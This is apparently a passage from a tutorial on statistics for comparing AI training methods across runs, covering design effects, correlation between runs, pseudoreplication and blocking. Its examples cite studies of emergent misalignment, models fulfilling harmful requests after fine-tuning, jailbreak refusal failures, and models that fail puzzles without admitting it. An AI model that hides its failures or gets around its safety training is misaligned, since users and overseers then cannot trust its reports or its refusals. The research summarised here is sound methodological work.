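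*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested four commercial models on the same 120 prompts, five times each, and recorded whether each response recommended an individual professional by name. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90. The 2,400 responses therefore estimate how often the models name somebody about as precisely as 407 independent responses would. For comparing the models, however, Żatuchin notes that this correction "would correct in the wrong direction", because all four models answered the same prompts. Two of the models named somebody in 21.8% and 9.3% of responses. The standard error of that difference is about 2.1 percentage points if the responses are independent. Multiplying its variance by 5.90 would raise the standard error to 5.0 points, but the shared prompts should bring it below 2.1.

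The same thing happens with real training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 copies of Google's language model BERT, trained from different random seeds. Knopov and Shvai examined how these copies labeled 872 sentences as positive or negative. All 25 got the same 82% of the sentences right, so the usual formula for a proportion gave a variance 3.6 times the actual variance in accuracy among runs. A planner who added the two variances would have asked for 20 runs per method when a comparison on that test set needed five.

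### What shared prompts leave behind

The prompts still contribute $\sigma^2_{\text{effect}}/P$, because the method may work better on some prompts than on others, so a different set would have given a different average effect. Knopov and Shvai point out that this term does not shrink with more runs and does not show up in the spread among them. A standard error computed from run-level rates alone therefore supports a claim only about the method on these prompts. To extend the claim to similar prompts, the team has to estimate this term from how much the difference between arms varies from prompt to prompt.

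With 500 unrelated prompts, the term is usually small. In the invented example with four runs per arm, it adds about 0.01 points to the standard error. But if the 500 prompts are 50 rewordings of each of ten scenarios, and the effect varies mainly between scenarios, the $P$ in this term is closer to ten. The term alone would then give a standard error of about 3 points.

The variation can be large. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, gave models 36 programming tasks, each with two formats of reviewer's feedback, and repeated every pair 13 times. Subtracting one format's result from the other's within a task removes the effect of the task's difficulty, but for one model the differences within a task still had a correlation of 0.95, because the new format consistently helped on particular tasks and did little on others. The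 resulting design effect of 12.4 means that the model's 468 pairs provide about as much information as 38 independent pairs, barely more than the number of tasks.

Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of retraining BERT to weaken its association of occupations with gender, using 25 runs per arm and test sentences about 60 occupations. The advantage of the more thorough method had a p-value of 0.005 when the statistical test allowed only for the choice of runs, 0.053 when it allowed only for the choice of occupations, and 0.132 when it allowed for both. The test items were therefore the larger source of error, as the formula would predict for an experiment with many runs and few items. The formula applies only loosely, however, because their measure of bias is a correlation, not an average of scores. Part of the rise to 0.132 may come from resampling runs and items at the same time, which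 Knopov and Shvai note counts the run-by-item variance about three times.

### Where the simple formula is only approximate

The design effect is good enough for judging whether a published result is unreliable, but less suitable for computing a final standard error, partly because it ignores shared prompts.

The formula uses one variance for both arms. A method that cuts a rate from 30% to 2% probably also makes the runs more alike, since their rates have little room to vary below 2%. The correct variance then replaces $2\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ with the sum of the two arms' run variances and changes the other terms in the bracket in the same way. A $\rho$ measured on the ordinary method may be very different from the new method's.

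The value of $\rho$ depends on the evaluation as well as the training method. Two scores from one run are likely to be more alike if the prompts are similar, so $\rho$ is an average over all pairs of prompts in a particular set. It can change when the team changes the prompts, the grader or the behaviour being measured.

The larger problem arises with few runs, because the design effect corrects the standard error but leaves the cut-off at 1.96, when six runs call for about 2.8. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example that tests whether two rats, measured ten times each, come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027. Treating the rats as the sample makes the standard error nearly four times as large, which puts the estimate 2.07 standard errors from 50. That would still be significant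 by the usual cut-off, with a p-value of about 0.04. But two rats provide very little information about how much rats vary, and the correct p-value is 0.287.

Standard software for clustered data doesn't fully solve this. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reports that, in simulated trials with six clusters and no small-sample correction, the false positive rate was about 8.5% for mixed-effects models and 18.5% for generalised estimating equations, another common method. Both rates are much lower than 70%, but the team with three runs per arm needs the corrected versions of these methods.

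### When to correct for a correlation

In the invented variances, prompts account for nine times as much of the variation as runs do, yet runs matter far more for the comparison. The size of a correlation is evidently a poor guide to whether the analysis should allow for it. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that economists had been relying on the size of the correlation, and propose that they consider how the data came about instead. Under their rule, researchers should cluster standard errors by a grouping if they sampled whole groups and left out others in the population, or if they assigned the treatment to whole groups. If they did neither, they should not cluster, even when clustering would change the answer.

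Abadie and colleagues illustrate this with census records of 2.6 million Americans. In one analysis, the "treatment" is living in a state where at least 55% of people had attended some college, so everyone in a state has the same treatment. Clustering by state raises the standard error of the effect on log earnings from 0.0012 to 0.0312, and their refined method does not improve on that figure. In the other analysis, the treatment is the person's own college attendance, which varies within states. Clustering raises the standard error to 0.0269, but the refined method gives 0.0035, so the ordinary clustered figure is nearly eight times too large.

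Both parts of the rule imply that the team should cluster by run. The team assigned each method to whole runs, and it sampled only a handful of the practically unlimited number of runs it could have trained, in which case the ordinary clustered standard error is not too large. It should cluster without first testing whether $\rho$ differs from zero, because with six runs that test could easily miss a nonzero $\rho$ even when the design effect is 8. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, reaches the same conclusion more directly by telling them to find the level at which the experiment independently redraws its conditions.

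The rule also applies to the prompts. Every prompt was used with both methods, so the team didn't assign methods to prompts. If the team wants to generalise beyond them, the prompts count as a sample. In the framework of Abadie and colleagues, sampling groups in this way adds variance only to the extent that the treatment effect differs between groups, which is the $\sigma^2_{\text{effect}}/P$ term again. If the prompts are a fixed checklist, the term goes away. A simulation in an earlier draft, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), shows how much including it anyway can inflate the standard error. The treatment helps in half of 100 groups and does equal harm in the other half, the data include every group in the population, and individuals receive the treatment at random. Clustering by group gives a standard error of 0.100, when the correct one is 0.004.

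The theory assumes a large number of groups, so the team can use it to choose which level to cluster at, but it doesn't guarantee accurate intervals from three runs per arm. It also handles only one grouping at a time, whereas the team's data are grouped by both run and prompt, so the variance formula is still useful.

Suppose, finally, that the team had instead tested a safety instruction by giving one checkpoint all 500 prompts, both with and without the instruction in front. The 1,000 scores would be just as correlated within the run as before, but the run's peculiarities would affect both conditions, so the team could ignore run-to-run variation in a claim about that checkpoint. To make a claim about models trained this way in general, the team would need several runs, because the instruction might work better on some than on others.

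## Measuring how much training runs differ

No theory predicts ρ for a new training method, so a team has to measure it by repeating the same training procedure several times. A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate. Using a value from someone else's experiment is also risky, because the values measured so far differ greatly between behaviours.

### Estimating the variance from a pilot

Suppose a team trains a few models by one method, as a pilot, and collects $m$ scores from each. Call the variance of the run-level rates $s^2$. The rates would differ a little even if every run had the same underlying rate, because each is an average of a limited number of scores. If the scores are 0 or 1, average $\bar{p}$, and are otherwise independent, this noise has a variance of about $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/m$. The rest is run variance:

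$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{run}} = s^2 - \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{m}.$$

Dividing $s^2$ by the noise gives the design effect $D$, and rearranging the design effect formula gives ρ:

$$D = \frac{s^2}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/m}, \qquad \hat{\rho} = \frac{D-1}{m-1}.$$

In the invented example, the variance of the run-level rates is 0.0036 among the three ordinary models and 0.0028 among the three new ones, which averages to 0.0032. With 500 scores per run, noise accounts for about 0.0004 of that average. Dividing 0.0032 by 0.0004 gives the design effect of 8 mentioned earlier, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.014. Subtracting the noise from the average leaves 0.0028, or a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points.

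Even a tiny test set can reveal large differences between runs. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small model's habit of answering one nonsense word with another, and tested each model on 20 prompts. Three runs with identical settings gave the nonsense answer 100%, 40% and 70% of the time. The variance of those rates is 0.09, and noise from using only 20 prompts explains about 0.01 of it. If the runs had shared one underlying rate, and the prompts were independent, differences this large would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. The estimate of ρ is about 0.4, so one run provides at most as much information as two or three independent scores.

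The simple subtraction removes too much when all the runs answer the same prompts. The quantity $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ includes differences in difficulty between prompts, and those affect every run alike. For the 25 copies of BERT, where the usual formula gave 3.6 times the actual variance, the subtraction would leave a negative number. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, derives an estimator that avoids this problem. For each of the $n$ prompts, compute the variance $v_i$ of its score across runs, then

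$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{run}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(s^2 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i v_i\right).$$

A prompt that every run refuses has a $v_i$ of zero and contributes no noise, however much its score differs from those of other prompts. The formula is unbiased for any kind of score, so a team with several responses per prompt can use the average of their scores. If the prompts are rewordings of a few scenarios, the team should average within each scenario first and let $n$ be the number of scenarios. Otherwise, a run's unusual behavior on one scenario will look like a general tendency.

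Either formula can give a negative estimate by chance. Researchers usually report this as zero, but with few runs, a zero is poor evidence that the runs don't differ.

For a finished experiment, the team can use $s^2$ as it stands, and needs to separate its two parts only to predict how precise a different design would be.

### How rough the estimate is

If run-level rates are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation depends only on the estimate and the number of runs:

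| Runs | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |

Published studies often use three training runs, which leaves the standard deviation between runs uncertain by a factor of 12. The variance, which determines how many runs a study needs, is uncertain by a factor of nearly 150.

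*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs of one fine-tuning recipe on a model with 36 billion parameters. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of reasoning in Greek. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The interval may be too narrow, because the scores don't look normally distributed. Two are almost identical and the third is far below them, which suggests that the recipe usually works but occasionally goes wrong. A small pilot can easily miss this kind of problem. If one run in ten goes wrong, a pilot of three runs has a 73% chance of including no bad runs.

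A team can estimate the variance between runs better by pooling, which means averaging the variances within each condition, if it is willing to assume that runs vary equally in all of them. The team in the invented example has two arms of three runs, which together give as much information about the variance as one arm of five. Its standard deviation of run-level rates is 5.7 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 16 points.

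Pooling also helps interpret measurements on very large models, where researchers can often afford only two runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds. They measured the effect as the difference between the two versions' alignment scores on a ten-point scale. For the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. For three of the models, the effect was statistically significant with only one of the two seeds.

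Two runs give almost no information about the spread for any one of these models. Pooling the five models with published figures for both seeds gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. This estimate is probably a little high, because these are the models in which at least one seed gave a significant effect. An effect of 3 or 4 points is large compared with this standard deviation, but an effect of 1 point, like the smaller of the two for Llama-3.1-70B, is not.

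### Real differences and test-set noise

Image classification researchers studied this kind of variation well before language models became the main concern, and some of their findings are reassuring. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) changed one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each, on five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. On the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling was about what they expected from the limited size of the test set alone.

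Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, which was more than the gap between the top two published methods at the time. But by the estimator above, the standard deviation of accuracy on all images of this kind was only 0.033 points, so about 95% of the variance was noise from the test set.

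This happens because each run gets a somewhat different set of borderline images right. In Jordan's example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. So the scores from one run are close to independent here, and ρ is almost zero, even though the runs disagree on thousands of predictions.

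An evaluator can distinguish the two situations by splitting the prompts at random into two halves, keeping related prompts together, and computing every run's rate on each half. If runs really differ, those with high rates on one half will tend to have high rates on the other. The covariance between the two sets of rates estimates the run variance, because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other. In Jordan's experiment, the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. With the variances in the invented example, the correlation between halves would be about 0.8. The check needs perhaps ten runs or more, because a correlation computed from only three can be far from the true value by chance.

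Jordan also found two exceptions: unstable training and test sets that differ from the training data. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT 1,000 times gave a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set, and the real standard deviation was 2.08 points. For the smaller version, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Models trained on photographs had a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on new photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, which is 58 times the variance.

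Safety evaluations are probably more like the exceptions, because they often measure something that training didn't directly reward, on prompts unlike the training prompts. But a gap between two seeds isn't enough to show that a particular evaluation is like them.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on each of two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds per condition. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 harmful requests and measured the share each model fulfilled, its harmfulness score. In the most extreme case, the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

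With 440 prompts per model, noise alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of five identical models by 4 or 5 points. It would produce a 9-point gap about 1% of the time for any one combination of model, dataset and number of passes. But there were 20 combinations, and the chance of at least one such gap among them is about one in five. The true chance is lower because the models shared their prompts. The 9-point gap is therefore weaker evidence of real differences between seeds than it looks. Taken at face value, it implies a standard deviation of about 4 points and a ρ of about 0.006, which would still make the usual standard error about half the correct one.

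Fraser and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned model five times, which shows how much of the variation comes from sampling responses. They also tested all the models at a temperature of zero, which removes the sampling noise, so any remaining gap between seeds is due to training. That gap could still be the kind Jordan describes, in which the models fulfil different requests among these 440 but would do equally badly on a larger set. The main result doesn't depend on the source of the variation, because fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially in every condition.

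### Twenty runs that admit failure at different rates

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of real differences between training runs in a safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers gave models Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target, and measured how often a model that failed to solve it admitted this.

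The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 1,000 worked examples, 135 of which ended with an honest report of failure. They then trained it for 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions and gave no direct reward for admitting failure. They ran this last stage 20 times with different seeds. Each final model answered 20 puzzles 24 times, for 480 responses per run. An automatic detector searched the failed responses for phrases such as "unable to find".

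The runs solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Their rates of admitting failure ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. Someone who trained only one of these models could conclude that the procedure preserves honesty about failure or that it mostly destroys it, depending on which one they trained.

The figures convert to design effects as follows:

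| | Admitting failure | Solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Scores per run | about 280 | 480 |
| Average rate | 63% | about 42% |
| Standard deviation between runs (points) | 18.5 | 4.7 |
| Standard deviation expected from noise (points) | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Design effect | 41 | 4.4 |
| ρ | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Effective sample size of one run | 7 | 110 |

So the same 20 models, answering the same puzzles, have a ρ about 20 times as large for one behaviour as for the other.

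The calculation is approximate. It treats the responses as independent, but there are only 20 distinct puzzles, too few for a run's quirks on particular puzzles to average out, and these quirks inflate both values of ρ. The number of failures also differs between runs, and different runs fail on different puzzles, so the admission rates are measured on somewhat different sets of prompts. Even with 20 runs, the interval for the standard deviation implies that ρ for admissions could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.31.

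Feng and colleagues picked the 20 puzzles because the starting model had failed them and admitted it. This choice could have skewed the results, so they also tested the runs on a full set of 100. On the 80 puzzles outside the original selection, admission rates still ranged from 12% to 88%. Solve rates on the full set had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, exactly what the simple noise formula predicts for 100 puzzles. The runs showed large real differences in admitting failure, while their solve rates matched or nearly matched Jordan's pattern.

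The measured spread between runs also depends on the detector, and the main one was deliberately strict. A much broader definition of admitting failure reduced the standard deviation from 18.5 points to 11.3, which cuts the variance by over 60%. Some runs that seemed to contain no admissions evidently had them in wording the strict detector missed.

The spread is not peculiar to this one model:

| Setting | Runs | Admits failure | SD (points) | Solves | SD (points) |
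|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, main experiment | 20 | 26–90% | 18.5 | 34–49% | 4.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, different starting model | 20 | 17–90% | 22.0 | 53–74% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 7–90% | 25.5 | 38–49% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, finding shortest paths | 20 | 0–99% | 34.9 | 46–61% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 19 | 0–77% | 28.1 | 15–56% | 12.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 8 | 6–63% | 23.8 | 30–62% | 10.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, different algorithm (PPO) | 8 | 67–81% | 4.7 | 23–26% | 1.3 |

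The 32B model was not fine-tuned on failure reports. Feng and colleagues asked for them in the prompt instead, so the variation doesn't depend on teaching the behaviour just beforehand. Solve rates also vary much more in the two larger models, so it is harder to say that admitting failure is unusually unstable there. But there is no sign that the variation in admitting failure goes away with size, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

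### Why identical procedures diverge

Training runs can still differ this much when the seed is fixed. Feng and colleagues fixed the seed and the order of the data, and changed only how the computer divided each batch of 32 responses into smaller pieces for processing. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Across six ways of dividing the batch, admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, at least as large as the one from changing the seed. All five repeats of a run with the same division on the same type of hardware reproduced it exactly. Changing the type of graphics processor moved the admission rate from 79% to 20%.

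In another test, they saved the complete training state partway through a run and restarted from it ten times, with different random sampling each time. From one state saved at step 150, the ten continuations ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, half of which tracked a meaningless code phrase instead of admissions. The median standard deviation across the eight was 10 points. So a run's outcome isn't fixed at the start. In the main experiment, the standard deviation grew from 6 points at step 15 to 18.5 at step 300, and a run's rank at step 150 barely predicted its rank at the end.

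Image classifiers are similarly sensitive. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left everything else alone. After a long training run, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. And in long runs, varying only the starting weights produced as much variation in accuracy as varying the starting weights, data order and image distortions together. A team therefore can't expect to reduce the variation in proportion by fixing some of the random choices. (Whether giving both arms the same seeds makes a comparison more precise is a separate matter, but these results give reason for doubt.)

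Sensitivity explains why runs drift apart, but not why they do so on some behaviours and agree on others. Feng and colleagues also tested this, using the phrase "Thanks for the question." In one version, they inserted it into a random half of the training examples. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. In the other version, a marker at the end of each prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, and 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 300. The reward ignored the phrase in both versions, but only the second version's training examples specified when to use it.

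This suggests a rough way to guess which behaviours will have a large ρ. Runs will probably behave similarly when the training data or the reward determines the behaviour. If a behaviour is merely left over from earlier training, small chance differences between runs can shift it in either direction. Many of the behaviours that safety researchers want to measure are left over in this way.

### Why a value of ρ doesn't transfer

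*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how much ρ can vary between measures of the same runs. Its three models differed by 7.7 points in accuracy, which implies a ρ of about 0.01. They failed to give their answer in the requested format 10%, 41% and 3% of the time, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.28. All three reasoned in Greek when asked in Greek, so the runs did not differ in that behaviour.

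How much runs differ depends as much on the training procedure as on the behaviour. Feng and colleagues found little variation in the eight runs with PPO, an alternative reinforcement learning algorithm. The interval for the standard deviation is about 3 to 10 points for these runs and 14 to 27 for the main experiment, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the PPO runs also solved far fewer puzzles, which may be why they had changed less. The spread was also small in a version of Qwen 1.5B trained on a stronger model's outputs, and three runs of Phi-4 all kept high rates of admission. These last two results are only suggestive, because with three runs each the true standard deviation could be six times the estimate.

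Researchers can also change training to reduce the variation. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged the model from drifting from its starting point on failed responses. Over 20 pairs of runs, the standard deviation of admission rates fell from 18.9 points to 8.9. (The first figure differs from 18.5 because they sampled new responses from the same models.) The solve rate also fell, by 6 points. Some of the reduction in standard deviation came from slower learning. When the ordinary runs had reached about the same solve rate, at step 150, their standard deviation was 13.9 points. The penalty worked better with the 7B model, where the standard deviation fell from 28.1 points to 9.0 and the solve rate rose by 7 points.

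Anyone comparing training with and without this penalty would need a pilot of each, because the variance between runs would be about four and a half times as large in one arm as in the other.

The table below lists values of ρ calculated from the published figures, along with $1/\rho$, the maximum number of independent scores that one run can be worth.

| Behaviour | Source | Runs | ρ | Ceiling |
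|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassifying photographs | Jordan | 60,000 | 0.000002 | 500,000 |
| Fulfilling harmful requests, most extreme case | Fraser and colleagues | 5 | 0.006 | 160 |
| Solving Countdown, 1.5B | Feng and colleagues | 20 | 0.007 | 140 |
| Admitting failure, 1.5B, with penalty | Feng and colleagues | 20 | 0.03 | 30 |
| Admitting failure, 1.5B | Feng and colleagues | 20 | 0.14 | 7 |
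| Ignoring the answer format | *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 3 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Admitting failure, 7B | Feng and colleagues | 19 | 0.36 | 3 |
| Giving a planted nonsense answer | Nautiyal | 3 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

These are not a representative sample of behaviours, because people tend to publish a measurement of run-to-run variation when they have found a lot of it. The values from three or five runs are also very rough.

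Some recent measurements on larger models are more encouraging. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used three seeds to train models on programming problems with reinforcement learning. The standard deviation of the solve rate across seeds was half a percentage point or less at 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion. The share of programs that exceeded their time or memory limits varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points in two settings of the 32B model. But the averages in those settings were 17% and 49%, so three seeds were more than enough to show that they differed.

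*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward schemes, again with three seeds each, using a measure of behavioural dependence. Under the scheme that rewarded accuracy, the three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant when tested within its own run. The average difference between the two schemes is 0.056, with a run-level standard error of about 0.055.

Finally, the value depends on how much of the training a team repeats. Feng and colleagues started all 20 runs in the main Countdown experiment from the same fine-tuned model, so the spread leaves out any variation that repeating the fine-tuning would have added. Variation from earlier stages of training can be large. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 models with 1 billion parameters from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three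 pretraining runs per set and two separate safety-training runs per pretrained model. They measured how often each model failed to refuse *jailbreaks*, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The choice of data explained 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the safety-training seed 19%.

Among models with the same data, the pretraining run accounted for somewhat over 60% of the variance, though the intervals around these shares are wide. A team that repeats only the safety training on one pretrained model would miss that variance. This is fine if the team wants to know how its method works on that model. But if it wants to claim that the method works on models of this kind, its pilot will considerably underestimate how much the runs differ.

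## Assigning an intervention to training runs

An experiment and a pilot have the same weakness if they repeat only the last stage of training. The team needs to check that each run repeated every part of training the claim covers before counting its six models as six replicates.

### When two runs are independent replicates

Two runs are independent replicates for a claim if the team redrew, separately for each run, everything the claim allows to vary. The claim must treat anything the runs share as fixed. Suppose all six models started from one pretrained base model that is unusually eager to agree with users. Subtracting one arm from the other cancels much of that eagerness. But the new method may work better on this base model than on others, and the spread among the six runs does not reflect that difference. The runs are therefore independent replicates only for a claim about this base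 model.

| Design | What each replicate repeats | What the result extends to |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pretraining | all of the training | models trained by this whole procedure |
| Fine-tuning runs from one base model | the fine-tuning | further fine-tuning of that base model |
| Forks from one mid-training state | training after the fork | other continuations of that state |
| Successive checkpoints of one run | nothing | the course of that run |

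*Fresh pretraining* supports the broadest claim. What makes the runs independent is the retraining itself, more than the choice of a new seed. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed, gave every copy the same safety training, and correlated the models' refusal behaviour across 3,212 prompts. Two models built on one pretraining run had a correlation of 0.985. For models built on separate runs, the correlation was 0.814 with different seeds and 0.844 with the same seed, so rerunning a seed produced almost as different a model as picking a new one. (On a fully deterministic set-up, the two copies would be identical and should count as one run.)

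*Fine-tuning runs from one base model* take much less compute than pretraining runs, but they are proper replicates only if the intervention is part of the fine-tuning, because replicates have to separate before the intervention enters. Chang and colleagues intervened earlier, by varying the pretraining data across 25 sets. With one model per set, the standard error of a set's average rate of failing to refuse is 3.44 points, and comparing two sets puts them in the wrong order 23% of the time. Three models from three pretraining runs reduce the standard error to 1.99 points. By a calculation from the published variance shares, three safety-training runs on a single pretrained model would reduce it only to about 3.0 points, and no number of them would reduce it below about 2.7.

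The same rule applies to *forks*, in which a team saves the full state of a run partway through and continues it in several ways. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) forked a 1-billion-parameter model into six branches, trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, and then gave them all the same post-training. One stage of post-training, which trained the models to prefer some responses to others, lowered the rate at which they refused harmful requests. The rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch trained on general web text and by 24.0 points in the branch trained on safety-related text. The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of only 0.9 over three seeds, but the seeds covered only the post-training and the evaluation. Each branch seems to have been trained on its 500 million tokens only once, so the 0.9 doesn't include any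 variation from repeating that training with the text in a different order.

Lu and colleagues have better evidence at the right level, since they repeated the comparison on a second model family and got losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points. They also show how much a result can depend on when the run is forked. On a slightly different set of prompts, the benefit of the safety text was 9.1 points when they forked after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. They attribute the decline to the 500 million tokens being a smaller share of all the text the model had been trained on.

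Counting *successive checkpoints* of one run as replicates is Hurlbert's temporal pseudoreplication. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the run, and does the same with any further training that starts from them. It then either clusters its standard errors by the original run or gives each original run its own term in the regression. (What a team can learn from the checkpoints of a single run is a separate problem.)

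When training has several stages, researchers must decide which ones to rerun for each seed. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the researchers reran every post-training stage for each of three seeds, starting each later stage from that seed's own checkpoint. The spread between seeds therefore includes variation that accumulated across those stages. One experiment in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied only the last stage, and all runs began it from the same starting point. The paper says that the resulting standard deviations do not measure variation in the full pipeline.

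### Shared datasets, reward models and searches

Runs can also share something the team made for the experiment, such as a dataset. Suppose the new method in the invented example trains on conversations, written by another model, in which an assistant politely corrects its user. The team generates one set of conversations and trains every new model on it. A second set generated from the same instructions might have been a little better or worse. The team has repeated the training several times but the generation only once, so it has tested the method only with this dataset.

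Suppose that datasets generated this way shift the rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that runs on the same dataset differ by 5.7 points. The team can train at most six runs with the new method.

| Datasets | Runs on each | True standard error of the arm's average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.8 |

With one dataset, the six runs would differ only by the run-to-run variation of 5.7 points, so the team would calculate a standard error of 2.3 points, half the true figure. With six datasets, the spread among the runs includes variation from both the datasets and the training runs, so the ordinary calculation is correct. Generating data usually costs much less than training on it, so it is normally best to generate a new dataset for every run. To measure how much variation comes from the datasets, the team needs at least two runs on some of them.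 It should then average the runs on each dataset and use the number of datasets as the sample size. Similarly, Sellam and colleagues train several task-specific models on each copy of BERT and average them before comparing copies.

The same problem arises with a *reward model*, which learns from people's preferences to score responses and supplies those scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten scoring heads trained on the same preference data disagreed substantially about the same responses. The ten heads shared one frozen language model, so reward models trained separately from the start would probably disagree more. If all treated runs are trained with the same reward model, they may all learn to exploit a single flaw in it, and their close agreement will look like strong evidence about the method.

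Hyperparameters are the settings a team chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The search for good ones depends partly on luck, and Bouthillier and colleagues found that this luck noticeably affects results. Ideally a team would repeat the search for every run, but there is rarely enough computing power to do so. They found that searching once and varying as many other things as possible across runs, including the data sample, came close to the ideal with one fifty-first of the computation. The two arms should at least get equally thorough searches. If the team tries 20 settings for its new method but takes the ordinary method's settings from an old paper, the comparison is biased towards the new method.

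If a team can't vary a shared item, it should narrow the claim, for example to "training on this dataset". *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a change as specific to one training recipe, meaning all the controllable parts of training. Extending the effect to another recipe requires an extra assumption, and running more seeds doesn't make that assumption safer.

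### Randomising and blocking

Doctors randomise patients so that the sicker ones don't all end up in one arm of a trial. Training runs don't differ in this way before they start, because seeds are interchangeable, but the conditions around them can differ. For example, a team that trains its three ordinary models in March and its three new ones in May may have updated a software library or moved to different machines in between.

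*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends two precautions. The first is to shuffle the order of the runs instead of doing all of one method in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The second is *blocking*, which means grouping runs that share a machine or a date and including both methods in every group. For six runs on three machines, the team could write the list like this before it starts:

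| Machine | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | new, seed 11 | ordinary, seed 12 |
| B | ordinary, seed 13 | new, seed 14 |
| C | ordinary, seed 15 | new, seed 16 |

Each machine runs both methods, and a coin toss for each machine decides which goes first. Any lasting difference between machines then affects both methods equally, and a change between the first and second runs does not systematically favour either. If the team has to upgrade its software halfway through, it should do so between blocks. It should score all six models together afterwards, in shuffled order and with one version of the grader, because a commercial grading model can also change between March and May.

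*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) shows the kind of ambiguity that blocking prevents. It describes a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model that scored 0.700 on one benchmark in its original run and 0.800 in each of three reruns. The reruns used new seeds, but also a different type of graphics processor. The paper gives the result as 0.775 ± 0.043, as though the four runs differed only by chance. That may be right, since even if the processor made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the odd run out would be the one on the other hardware. But the same scores would also fit a processor effect of 0.1 and no variation between seeds.

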